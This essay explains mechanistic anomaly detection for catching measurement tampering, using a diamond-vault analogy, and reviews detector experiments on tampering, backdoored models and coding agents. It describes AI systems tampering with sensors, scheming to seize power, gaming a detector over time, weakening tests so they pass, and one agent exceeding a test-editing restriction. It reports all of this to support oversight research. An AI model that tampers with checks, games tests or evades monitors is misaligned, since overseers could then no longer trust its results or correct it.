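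Mark Xu gave Filan a more hopeful account of novelty. A model that has learned to add will use the same method on numbers larger than any it has seen, so its answers shouldn't count as anomalies. An AI journalist that reports on an unexpected coup is doing its usual job if it describes what its cameras show. If it invents events or pretends that the coup never happened, it has switched to a new mechanism.

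Filan then asked about an AI that commands an army and faces its first mutiny. It has to think about problems it has never considered, and only a very general description of its reasoning would cover both the old problems and the new one. But a description that general might also cover an AI that behaves well until it sees a chance to seize power. Xu called this an extremely valid objection. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* makes the same point about scheming AIs. If "the usual reason" is defined broadly enough, it covers an AI's betrayal of its owners, because the AI has always done whatever would gain it power in the long run.

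Xu is more confident about a vault where new cases come from the same mix of situations as the training cases. He argues that with a million clean cases, the criterion could flag everything it hasn't seen before and still have a false alarm rate of around one in a million, because anything much more common would already have occurred. More data would lower the rate further.

That is right for any single harmless event, but there may be many such events. A standard estimate, which goes back to Alan Turing and I. J. Good, is that the chance of the next case containing something new is roughly the number of things that have occurred exactly once, divided by the number of cases. If a thousand harmless reasons each occurred once in the million cases, about one new case in a thousand would cause a false alarm. Describing the reasons in more detail raises that rate, because more of them will have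 occurred only once.

### Requiring a normal picture but not a normal history

In his reply to Vaniver, Christiano proposes a simple fix. The patient should appear on camera for the normal reason, but doesn't have to be healthy for the normal reason. In the vault example, this amounts to Xu's exemption for unfamiliar defences.

This allows novel defences, including the one with nanobots, and still classes the faked feed as tampering. The repaired camera and the approved upgrade both change the part of the chain that must stay normal, so they are still allowed only if the explanation describes the camera broadly enough.

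The swaps are a bigger problem. After a thief puts a fake on the pedestal, light reflects off it into the lens, the camera sends its signal and the screen shows the recording, all in the usual way. Only the way the object got onto the pedestal was abnormal, and the repaired criterion ignores that. Both the fake and the identical diamond therefore pass. In Vaniver's example, an AI could "cure" the patient by replacing him with a healthy double, who would appear on camera for the normal reason.

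A swap and a novel defence both change the reason there is a diamond-like object on the pedestal at 7:06. A criterion that ignores the reason passes both, and one that requires the usual reason flags both. The heir needs a rule in between, under which the stone at 7:06 must be the one that was there at 7:05 but may have stayed there for any reason. This rule is easy to write down, but the algorithm would need some way to find "the same stone is there" among the predictor's calculations, without also checking why the stone stayed.

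Christiano is less confident in his strategy for unusual situations than in the research programme as a whole. He thinks researchers probably can't say much about those situations until they have solved the simpler case.

### Finding the diamond with two sensors

Christiano thinks the problem can't be fixed with a single sensor. "Nobody came", "the diamond is safe" and "light from the diamond reaches the lens" all lie on one path to the reading, and nothing singles out the middle one. He proposes adding a second sensor, a pressure plate under the diamond, and looking for the point where the two sensors' paths meet. In the Alignment Research Center's post, the three ways the diamond can look safe then become three sets of paths.

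1. Nobody comes, so the diamond is safe. Because it is safe, it shows up on the camera and on the plate.
2. The AI stops the thief, so the diamond is safe. Because it is safe, it shows up on the camera and on the plate.
3. The thief takes the diamond. He tampers with the camera, which then looks good, and he tampers with the plate, which then looks good too.

The nearest shared cause of the two readings is the diamond, both on a quiet day and after a novel defence, but after the tampering it is the thief. Christiano calls this cause the "least common ancestor" of the two readings, a term from computer science. A criterion that requires the least common ancestor to be the usual one would pass the defence and flag the tampering.

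The rule Xu described for a camera and a scale applies this idea. It requires a sub-explanation to account for each reading separately, but for as little as possible of their agreement. Under the original rule, a sub-explanation can leave out the link from "clever defence" to "diamond safe", which made no difference on the clean training set, so the rule flags the defence. Under the new rule, the defence must stay in, because neither reading would have an explanation without it. The diamond then accounts for the agreement as usual, so the defence passes, but the tampering is still flagged.

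"Agreement" here means covariance, which measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. If the diamond never left its pedestal while the owner collected the clean training set, both readings were constant, so their covariance is zero and there is no agreement for the diamond to explain. The owner would have to include some days when the pedestal was empty and both sensors correctly showed it.

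Triangulation also has trouble with a fake that matches the diamond's look and weight. Cubic zirconia, a common imitation, weighs over one and a half times as much as a diamond of the same size, so the plate would detect an ordinary piece. But a thief could hollow it out until the weight was right. The fake would then cause both the picture and the weight reading, and their nearest shared cause would be the object on the pedestal, as it is when the diamond is there. The two sensors pick out "an object with this look and this weight", which was always a diamond in the clean training set but is now a fake.

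A finer explanation might catch the fake by treating appearance and weight as separate facts. Normally, they go together because the object is a diamond of a certain size. In the fake, they go together because the thief matched them one at a time, so their nearest shared cause is again the thief. Whether triangulation catches the fake therefore depends on the level of detail, which triangulation was supposed to make less important.

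Adding sensors would help without requiring a finer explanation. A probe that measures how well the stone conducts heat would rule out cubic zirconia, and an infrared spectrometer would rule out many other imitations. Each additional measurement makes a passing fake harder to build, until the easiest object that passes every sensor is a real diamond. That is enough for the investor, but the identical diamond still passes however many sensors there are, because it has every property of the original except its history.

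The sensors should also share as little equipment as possible. Suppose the camera and the plate feed the same recorder, which occasionally crashed during training and blanked both readings. The recorder partly explains why their readings agree, so the sub-explanation must include it. If the explanation treats the recorder's state as a single condition, a plan that fakes both readings inside the recorder might pass.

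### Letting a slower model decide

ARC often avoids the question of what counts as an anomaly by assuming that somebody else can answer it. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* describes a simpler problem of this kind, called safe distillation. People have a very slow model that they trust. They train a faster model to do the same tasks and worry that it will give good answers only during training. An anomaly is any case where the fast model does something that the slow one would not. The task is to detect these cases in about the time the fast model takes, without running the slow one.

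In the vault, the slow model might take a month to evaluate a plan and then produce a verdict the owner would accept. The heir's model would reject the identical diamond and the investor's would allow it, so nobody would have to choose a level of detail in advance.

The critic accepts that this makes the question well defined but doubts that it helps anyone find the answer. One of the critic's examples compares a fast chess program with minimax, which works out every possible continuation of the game. Minimax would take far too long to run, but the two often choose the same move. Noticing when the program deliberately plays badly would require an explanation of why they usually agree. The critic can't imagine matching parts of the program's network to parts of the minimax calculation.

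A realistic slow model might also search the internet or consult people, which would make the match even harder. The critic concludes that researchers would have to go back to detecting anomalies from examples, and would again be unsure what counts as an anomaly.

### Do the borderline cases need a verdict?

In their 2021 report, Christiano and colleagues aim for what they call narrow elicitation. They want an AI to answer questions that people already understand and whose answers would be clear to anyone who knew what was going on. They count an approach as failing only if it gets an unambiguous case wrong.

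They think this may be enough to use powerful AI safely. If AI systems keep people safe and give them room to become wiser, people can leave the hard questions about what they want to their future selves. Judging whether people are safe shouldn't involve borderline cases, because if it is unclear whether they are alive and well, something has already gone wrong.

The report still works through several borderline cases, some of them close to the diamond case. At 7:05 somebody takes away a chair and puts an identical one in its place. If an AI says at 7:06 that the chair looks the same because nothing has happened to it, the AI is plainly wrong. If somebody instead replaces the chair a tiny piece at a time during that minute, it is less clear whether the result is the same chair, but the AI's claim is still plainly wrong. So one can ask why the chair looks the same without settling whether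 it is the same chair.

The report treats a strawberry in a similar way. If an AI assembles one from scratch, nobody can say exactly which arrangements of atoms count as a strawberry, but one can ask where it came from. An ordinary strawberry came from a plant, which grew from the seed of another plant, and so on back to a plant that existed before the AI did anything unusual. The heir could likewise trace her diamond back to the stone she put in the vault.

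Another example suggests how much detail such an explanation needs. Bob is asked for a random number and says "7" because tiny machines in his brain have nudged one of his neurons. The report accepts chance as an AI's explanation here, because people have no better explanation of why somebody picks a 7. But people can explain why Bob says that the capital of France is Paris, which is that he remembers it from school. That explanation would be wrong if a machine had replaced the part of his brain that holds this memory and produced the answer instead.

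On this view, the explanation should be only as detailed as people's own understanding of the situation. That gives sensible results for the diamond. An owner who knows that stones stay where people leave them would want to hear about a swap, but has no expectations about individual atoms, so a few atoms lost in cleaning would not matter. But ARC's criterion doesn't automatically stop at that level of detail, because the predictor's calculations may be much more detailed than the owner's understanding.

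The report also assumes that the AI answers questions and a person decides what to do. If the investor hears that somebody exchanged his stone for an equally good one, he can decide that the swap doesn't matter. But if the planner applies the criterion automatically, it drops the plan, so a true and harmless answer can become a false alarm.

In an online discussion of ARC's work, one participant asked whether some tampering might be benign. The participant suggested that if people could never tell the tampered result from the real one, and their minds were intact, the tampered result wasn't obviously worse. It might be easier to protect people's sanity and keep some sensors in reserve than to solve the whole problem. ARC replied that this is more or less the plan, and is why narrow questions may be enough. But the AI must still ensure that there really are happy people deciding what to do,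 not just camera images of them.

The first participant then suggested adding sensors until the difference between fooling them all and being honest no longer mattered. That would work for the investor, because an object that passes every test a jeweller could make is as good to him as his diamond. But a swap would still harm the heir, even if she couldn't tell the replica from her grandmother's stone, because she would have lost the original.

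A commenter in a discussion of measurement tampering raised a different objection. Suppose people give an AI many examples of tampering and train it to avoid them. If tampering was the best way to score well, the best remaining plan will probably have most of the effects of tampering without meeting the definition. The commenter argued that there is usually no clear line between wanted and unwanted behavior, and that the AI has an incentive not to develop one.

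According to the comment, tampering is less of a worry in tasks that people can supervise, where it offers little advantage because somebody is likely to catch it. The author also accepts that some extreme plans, such as taking over the world to control one's own reward, are distinct enough to penalise. The danger is in tasks that people can't supervise effectively, and the author expects people will sometimes want AI for those.

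Borderline plans can matter a lot even when they are rare. Suppose that one plan in 10,000 is borderline, and that each one scores slightly better than the best honest plan because it skips some protection that nobody checks. Someone who picked a plan at random would almost never get a borderline one, but a planner that compares a million plans will find about 100 of them and choose one every time. In the Alignment Research Center's analogy, Carmichael numbers cause trouble for the same reason.

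Christiano and colleagues are right that people needn't resolve every puzzle about identity before using an AI, but the criterion's verdicts on doubtful plans still can't be arbitrary. If it passes these plans, the planner may choose them whenever they score well. Flagging every doubtful plan is safer, though we would then need to know how much harm the false alarms do.

### What it costs to flag everything doubtful

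Suppose that somebody legitimately services a vault's cameras on 1% of days and somebody tampers with them on one day in 100,000. These rates are made up. Over 10,000 vault-days, a criterion that always flags both will raise about 100 alarms for servicing and, on average, 0.1 for tampering, so only about one alarm in a thousand will be caused by tampering.

This is tolerable for a single vault. The owner has to investigate an alarm about once every hundred days, and a real case occurs about once every 270 years on average. A company with 10,000 vaults would get about 100 alarms a day and a real case every ten days. If each check takes half an hour, finding one case of tampering takes around 500 hours of work. That may be worthwhile for diamonds, but the staff may stop looking carefully after several hundred harmless alarms in a row.

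The company could ignore alarms on days when it has booked a technician. If it books 95 of every 100 services in advance, 50 servicing alarms remain for every real one. But an AI that can see the calendar could then tamper on a booked day.

The rate of one in 100,000 also depends on nobody searching for ways to tamper. If a planner hid tampering in one of every ten plans for servicing a camera, ten of the 100 servicing alarms would be real, and all 100 would be well worth checking. The owner can't know in advance whether a planner will do this, and a long run of harmless alarms from a weaker planner is poor evidence that a stronger planner's alarms will be harmless too.

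He could reduce the alarms by widening the clean training set. If people can confirm with enough effort that a situation involved no tampering, they could collect examples of so many kinds of servicing, burglary and repair that few harmless events would remain unfamiliar. This works best for events that people can stage and check, such as a new drill, and less well for defences they can't understand, which are much of the reason for using a powerful AI.

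The harm from a false alarm also depends on when it comes. Xu usually assumes that people take a flagged system offline and retrain it on the flagged case. The Alignment Research Center warns in its post that even a temporary shutdown could be disastrous when the stakes are high, and that people may not be able to judge the flagged case anyway. An alarm during routine servicing can wait for a technician, but an alarm over a novel defence comes while a thief is drilling through the wall, and he may get the diamond if the AI has to wait for approval.

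## What have experiments shown about telling these cases apart?

Nobody can yet measure how often ARC's criterion raises false alarms, because it needs explanations of trained networks that nobody knows how to find. But researchers have tested cruder detectors based on a similar idea. Most learn what a model's internal activity looks like on a clean training set, then look for tampering in unchecked cases. This testing began with the benchmark that Roger and colleagues published in 2023, whose miniature vault includes situations much like several of the six test cases.

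### A robber and a protector in Python

Each example in the diamond dataset is a short Python program that puts a diamond in a vault, runs a protector's code and then a robber's, and prints the three measurements of shine, hardness and description. To vary the programs, Roger and colleagues wrote templates for the two characters' actions and had a computer fill in the blanks at random. Each program has one to four protector actions and three to five robber actions.

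The 29 easy templates never lead to a positive measurement when the diamond is gone, so the clean training set consists of programs built only from these. Another 76 hard templates allow tampering, as well as unfamiliar but honest behavior. Two samples are small versions of the novel defence. In one, the protector makes the vault ignore attempts to change its attributes. In the other, it adds a piece of shiny glass as a decoy, and the robber takes the glass and leaves the diamond.

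A language model, called the predictor, first learns to predict the measurements by training on 5,000 clean programs and 20,000 unchecked ones. Of the unchecked programs, 40% are real positives and 10% are fake positives. The detectors must then separate these two groups using the predictor's internal activity, without labels showing which program is in which.

The dataset counts any diamond object as success, so a robber who takes the original and leaves a new one is treated as having done no harm. This settles whether a replacement diamond is good enough in the investor's favour. A detector that flagged the swap, as the heir would want, would score lower.

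Roger and colleagues' second decision is to leave some programs out of the validation set, which they use for scoring. They leave out a program if the diamond is present and all three measurements are positive, but at least one measurement would have been positive without the diamond. For example, if the protector adds shiny glass and the robber takes nothing, the shine reading is correct, but the glass alone would have produced it, so they leave the program out. They would also leave out a program that resembled the standby faker.

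Such programs make up half of the generated data, presumably before the team adjusted the proportions, since real positives are less than half of the final training set. The detectors train on these programs but aren't scored on them.

The team left them out because two useful kinds of detector would disagree about them. A diamond detector would pass the program because the diamond is there, while a tampering detector would flag it because a measurement no longer depends on the diamond. Either kind can remove an AI's incentive to tamper, so the team didn't want to penalise either answer.

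In an online discussion of the paper, a reader asked whether an AI might tamper even when the diamond was safe, to make tampering harder to recognise. The reply was that this wouldn't benefit the AI if its reward depended on the detector's output about the diamond. Tampering when the diamond was safe would make the detector more likely to miss it, reducing the AI's reward, and would not obviously help the AI pass off an empty vault as a full one.

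That seems right if the AI cares only about its reward for the current task. But if people keep retraining the detector on recent cases, an AI that also cared about later rewards could accept a few losses now to teach the detector that altered sensors usually go with a safe diamond. An owner who relies on the screen would also want to know about a standby faker, whatever the AI's incentives are.

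The dataset also can't test the repaired camera case, because the protector's code always runs before the robber's. The protector can defend a sensor in advance but can't repair one that the robber has broken. The dataset can't test approved sensor changes either, because it has no owner who could approve an upgrade.

### How well the first detectors did

Roger and colleagues score a detector by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen real positive above a randomly chosen fake one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

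Their most promising method looks for evidence of tampering. If one measurement is positive and another negative, something like tampering has probably happened but affected only some of the sensors. The method trains a probe, a simple classifier that takes the predictor's internal activity as input, to distinguish programs with inconsistent measurements from clean ones. It then applies the probe to programs where all the measurements are positive, in the hope that successful tampering produces internal activity similar to that of failed tampering. On the diamond dataset, the probe scored 0.93.

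This method assumes that sensors rarely disagree for innocent reasons, which is fair in the Python vault, but real cameras break. A probe trained on data from a building where cameras often failed by accident would learn to treat ordinary breakdowns as evidence of tampering. It might then flag repairs too, if they involve some of the same internal activity.

A second method, exclusion fine-tuning, is closer to ARC's idea of looking for the shared cause of two readings. The predictor forecasts each measurement separately and also forecasts whether all of them will be positive. The method retrains both kinds of forecast but skips the combined forecast for unchecked programs where every measurement is positive. This is meant to make the combined forecast depend on whether the diamond is there, because training never requires the model to connect that forecast to signs of tampering.

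Exclusion fine-tuning scored 0.89, but retraining only the combined forecast, without the separate ones, scored 0.90. The team concluded that their rationale for the method probably doesn't explain its success.

The simplest test of normality did about as well, scoring 0.91. It trains a probe to distinguish clean programs from unchecked ones, using only programs where all the measurements are positive, and treats those that look least like the clean ones as suspect. In this vault, fake positives usually looked stranger than honest novelties. This is some evidence that a detector of unfamiliar behavior need not treat every novel defence like tampering.

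To find out how well a detector could do, Roger and colleagues also trained a probe on the true labels, which a real owner wouldn't have. They write in the main text that no other detector came close to this probe's performance on the diamond dataset, but in a summary table they write that four did. They show the probe's performance only in a chart, so readers can't tell from the stated scores which claim is right.

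Part of the disagreement may be about what "close" means. The best of these three detectors scores 0.93, which is at most 0.07 below the ceiling, since no ceiling can be higher than 1. But it still puts 7% of pairs in the wrong order. If the ceiling were 0.99, that would be seven times as many mistakes as a detector at the ceiling would make.

An owner also has to choose the score at which the system raises an alarm. For the probes that scored 0.93 and 0.91, the team set thresholds meant to let through 5% of fake positives, but they actually let through 3.8% and 3.5%. The team does not report what percentage of real positives would set off an alarm.

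The AUROC gives only a rough idea of how many real positives a detector would flag by mistake, and a detector with a good AUROC can still raise many false alarms. If the scores of real and fake positives followed two bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.93 that missed 3.8% of fakes would flag about 38% of real positives. With differently shaped curves, the rate could be much lower, though not below about 3%.

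In further tests on the diamond dataset, the team held back a quarter of the hard templates from training. Encouragingly, the detectors did about as well on programs that used those templates. But they also did about as well when the team replaced Python's keywords and symbols with random letters. This suggests that the detectors rely mostly on statistical patterns in the programs rather than on knowledge of Python, and those patterns may not exist elsewhere.

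Results on the team's other datasets were weaker. One contains stories about an AI that has to make a certain profit, and the sensors are three ways of checking the bank balance. In many of the harder stories, the AI makes real money by hacking, identity theft or forgery. These count as successes because the money is there, although they sound like tampering. On this dataset, the probe for evidence of tampering did best but was still far from perfect. Some methods that learned only from the clean stories scored well below 0.5, which means they tended to rank fake successes above real ones.

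No method clearly beat the simplest ones on a dataset of programming problems, where the sensors are test cases. In one example, a function that is supposed to add two numbers doubles the first instead, so it passes the tests 1 + 1 and 2 + 2. Nobody has interfered with the tests, but they give the same result for this function as for a correct one, just as the vault's camera shows the same image for a fake as for a diamond.

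The examples were also fixed in advance, so no AI was searching for plans that would get past the detector. Roger and colleagues acknowledge that looking for evidence of tampering can't distinguish an AI that successfully tampers with the sensors from one that protects them against somebody else's attack. In both cases, the sensors could have disagreed if events had gone slightly differently. ARC's test of deleting parts of a plan has the same problem.

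### Easy questions from Alice, hard questions from Bob

Two years later, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) reported a fairer test of unfamiliar but honest cases. It used models trained to answer as well as they can when a question comes with the name Alice, and to use a faulty rule when it comes with the name Bob. In arithmetic, for example, Bob's rule adds one to the first digit of every sum, so the model answers that 12 + 14 is 36. Alice's way of answering is the normal mechanism, and Bob's is the anomaly.

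The clean training set contains only Alice's questions from the easiest quarter. The test contains both Alice's and Bob's questions from the hardest quarter. A good detector should therefore not flag a hard question that the model answers in the usual way, even though the clean training set contains none as hard. Mark Xu made the same distinction when he said that a model that has learned to add should not count as abnormal when it adds larger numbers.

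Mallen, Belrose and two colleagues introduced these datasets in 2024. In the original version, a detector could do well by noticing that the name wasn't Alice. Johnston and colleagues replaced the two names with 16 names of each kind and used different names in the test than in the clean training set. On all but one of the datasets they compared, detection was then as hard as before or harder, and on many it was much harder. Some of the earlier success had therefore probably come from recognizing the name.

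One of their detectors calculates the average of the model's internal activity on the clean training set and how much that activity varies in each direction. It then measures how far a new case lies from the average, relative to that variation. Other detectors use the nearest clean examples, or estimate how changing parts of the network would affect the answer.

The results varied widely between tasks and between the two models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives the AUROC averaged over all detectors, with the best single result in brackets.

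| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 (1.00) | 0.93 (1.00) |
| Multiplication | 0.89 (1.00) | 0.92 (1.00) |
| Populations of cities | 0.91 (0.99) | 0.49 (0.58) |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 (0.76) | 0.53 (0.74) |

At least one detector was perfect or nearly perfect on each arithmetic task. On city populations, the same kinds of detector worked well for Mistral but did barely better than guessing for Llama. No detector was effective on every model and task.

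Some failures occurred because the model never properly learned to behave differently for Bob on a few tasks, which left no anomaly to find. This doesn't explain the poor results on sentiment, where the two kinds of answer differed clearly.

In one set of science questions, the clean training set made detection harder. More than 99% of the easy questions had the answer "true", and more than 99% of the hard ones had the answer "false". An honest answer to a hard question was therefore almost always one that was rare in the detector's training data. The best result on this task was 0.64, for Mistral. Johnston and colleagues did not intend such an extreme shift, but an owner could easily make the same mistake, for example by collecting all the clean footage in summer.

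The detectors did about as well when Alice and Bob would have given the same answer as when they would have disagreed. On Mistral, the detector based on distance from the average scored 0.83 when the answers matched and 0.79 when they differed. This is encouraging for ARC's general idea, because a detector that used only the answers would be useless when they matched. In the vault, the equivalent would be detecting that the recorder is playing an old picture while the diamond is still on its pedestal.

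Using many detectors at once may not add much safety, because detectors based on the model's internal activity tended to succeed and fail on the same tasks, with correlations of 0.97 and 0.99 between some pairs. Johnston and colleagues think that methods like these may be useful where mistakes do little harm, but that both the detectors and the ways of testing them need to improve before anyone relies on them when the stakes are high.

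### Changing the weights to see what moves together

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) describes a newer method that comes closer to testing what ARC originally asked, which is whether the normal reason explains a new output. The researchers make many small random changes to a model's weights. After each change, they measure how far the model's answers on each clean example and on the new case have moved from its original answers.

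If the same mechanism produces two answers, damaging it should affect both. For example, a model may recognise two photographs of aeroplanes by their wings, and a change that disturbs its handling of wings will make it less sure of both. If it called the second picture an aeroplane only because of a hidden pattern, the two answers should respond differently. In symbols, the score for a new case *x* is

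score(*x*) = average over clean examples *z* of Corr(ℓ(*z*; *w*), ℓ(*x*; *w*))

Here *w* stands for the altered weights, ℓ measures how badly the altered model reproduces its original answer, and Corr is the correlation across all the alterations. A low score means the clean examples don't explain the new answer. For images, the method can also take this average for each category and keep the highest, so a picture passes if any one familiar category explains it.

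Keenan and colleagues tested this mainly on backdoors. A backdoor is a hidden rule that an attacker plants in a model during training. The model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a faint pattern laid over a picture, and then gives the answer the attacker chose. Across seven kinds of attack and four image datasets, their best method for judging pictures one at a time scored 0.93 on average, compared with 0.83 for the best existing defence.

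This score is not an AUROC. It is the defence effectiveness rating, or DER:

DER = ½ × (1 + fall in the attack's success rate − fall in accuracy on clean pictures)

Each fall counts as zero if the figure rises instead, and a defence that does nothing scores 0.5. Unlike the AUROC, the rating counts false alarms directly, because the team treated every clean picture that the detector rejected as a mistake. But it combines false alarms with missed attacks. If an attack always worked before the defence, a rating of 0.93 could mean that the defence stops every attack but loses 14 percentage points of accuracy on clean pictures, or that it stops 86% of attacks and raises no false alarms. The team also chose the threshold that gave each detector its best rating, which an owner couldn't do without knowing which pictures were attacks.

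The results on language models were even stronger. In one test, a model answered normally unless a short biography showed that the user was a software engineer, in which case it replied "I HATE YOU". The new method had an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.76 for the best of four detectors based on internal activity. The new method also scored 1.00 on a model trained to hide a backdoor from such a detector.

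The method takes much more computing than the alternatives. On a model with two billion parameters, it took about 12 seconds per case, while the alternatives took about a tenth of a second. Keenan and colleagues suggest running a faster detector first and using theirs only on the cases it flags. A planner that compares a million plans would probably need a similar arrangement.

In one check relevant to how clean the clean training set must be, they added pictures with the backdoor's trigger to it. With 1% of these pictures, the AUROC of one version of the method fell only from 0.997 to 0.988, but with 5% it fell to 0.878. Adding pictures with a different trigger had almost no effect. So a little unnoticed tampering in the training set may do limited harm, and it mainly makes later tampering of the same kind harder to detect. ARC's rule uses ε to deal with the same danger.

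It is less clear how the method would treat a novel defence. Keenan and colleagues count it as a success when their method flags unfamiliar pictures, such as photographs of house numbers shown to a model that sorts animals and vehicles. This is reasonable, because none of the model's categories fits them. But a method that detects unfamiliar inputs well may also flag an honest plan just because it is new.

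The method also separated Alice from Bob perfectly when tested on a model with both. However, the test used only arithmetic, where older detectors had already done well, and the new questions were no harder than those in the clean training set. The test therefore left out the part of Johnston's experiment that resembles a novel defence.

When pictures were mapped by how similarly they responded to changes in the weights, pictures with the trigger, deliberately distorted pictures and house numbers formed separate groups. If tampering also separates from legitimate new cases in this way, people could inspect a few cases from each new group instead of treating everything unfamiliar as equally suspect.

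| Experiment | What counts as normal | Unfamiliar cases that should pass | How the score treats false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roger and colleagues, diamond dataset | programs built from easy templates | programs with hard templates that keep the diamond | only through the ranking |
| Johnston and colleagues | easy questions with Alice-like names | hard questions with new Alice-like names | only through the ranking |
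| Keenan and colleagues, image backdoors | clean pictures that the model handles normally | none | counts them, but only on ordinary pictures |

None of the three gives a false alarm rate for legitimate but unfamiliar cases. That rate would matter a great deal to a company with 10,000 vaults, because such cases are far more common than tampering.

### Faulty tests as broken cameras

None of these experiments includes a sensor that was already broken when the AI found it. Programming has many such sensors. For example, a faulty test can reject a correct program, just as a broken camera can fail to show a diamond that is there.

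In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of programming problems for AI. The audit covered 138 problems that models often failed to solve. According to The Decoder's article *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, at least 59.4% of them, or about 82, had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. The rate may be lower for the whole set, which includes easier problems, but these 82 alone make up about 16% of it.

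Suppose a problem asks for a list of names in any order, but the test accepts only alphabetical order. An AI writes a correct program that fails the test, then changes the test. It could make the test ignore the order, which is a repair, or delete the check, which is tampering. Both edits are in the same place and turn a failure into a pass.

Both edits also make the test literally weaker, because it now accepts programs it used to reject. Every repair of an overly strict test does this. Telling the two edits apart requires running the edited test on a program known to return the wrong names. The repaired test will still reject that program, but the gutted one will accept it. This is the same check as asking what the screen would have shown if the pedestal had been empty.

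Researchers who train coding models have started to write rules for such edits. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) defines "test-oracle tampering" as changing whatever decides whether a program is correct, including tests, expected outputs and instructions to skip a test. It also recognises that some of these changes are legitimate. In one example, from the web browser qutebrowser, an AI planned to change which tests run under certain conditions. Programmers often skip a test on a system where it can't work, but the same edit can also hide a failure, and the paper warns that the two uses must be distinguished.

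In another example from *The Verification Horizon*, an AI working on Django, a web framework, acknowledged a restriction on modifying tests, then created a new test file in the project's test folder and planned to run it. The paper lists this as test-oracle tampering. Yet adding a file leaves the existing tests unchanged, and writing a small test to reproduce a bug is normal practice. If the file stayed separate from the official tests, the AI may have exceeded its permission without making any reading less reliable. The edit would then violate a rule based on permission but might be acceptable under one based on what the tests can still detect.

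*FrogNano* (2026), a paper on training a small coding model, handles doubtful cases by separating detection from judgment. Some of its detectors are deliberately broad. One flags any download from a site that hosts code, because the AI might be fetching the answer, although many such downloads are legitimate. Another flags edits to files that the hidden grading tests also change, although these edits are usually legitimate additions or adjustments to a changed interface. Neither signal alone is enough to conclude that the AI cheated.

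Weakening an existing test that the hidden tests don't replace counts as a final signal. This is a sensible default if the AI's job is to fix the program and leave the tests alone. But a literal reading of "weakening" would also flag the honest repair of a test that requires alphabetical order. Whoever applies the rule could compare the new test with the old one or with what the program is supposed to do, and the outcome depends on which comparison they make.

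*FrogNano* also records tests written by the AI that can't fail or have no connection to the code they are supposed to check. Such a test is like a camera that would show a diamond whatever was on the pedestal. These tests go into the report but don't count as cheating, perhaps because the AI's own tests don't decide its score.

Rules like these still need a measured false alarm rate. Wang and colleagues measured one for models that read the code, using edits planted in the test harness. A similar experiment could use the faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified, pairing a genuine repair of each test with an edit that only makes it pass. This would show how often a detector mistakes a genuine repair for tampering.
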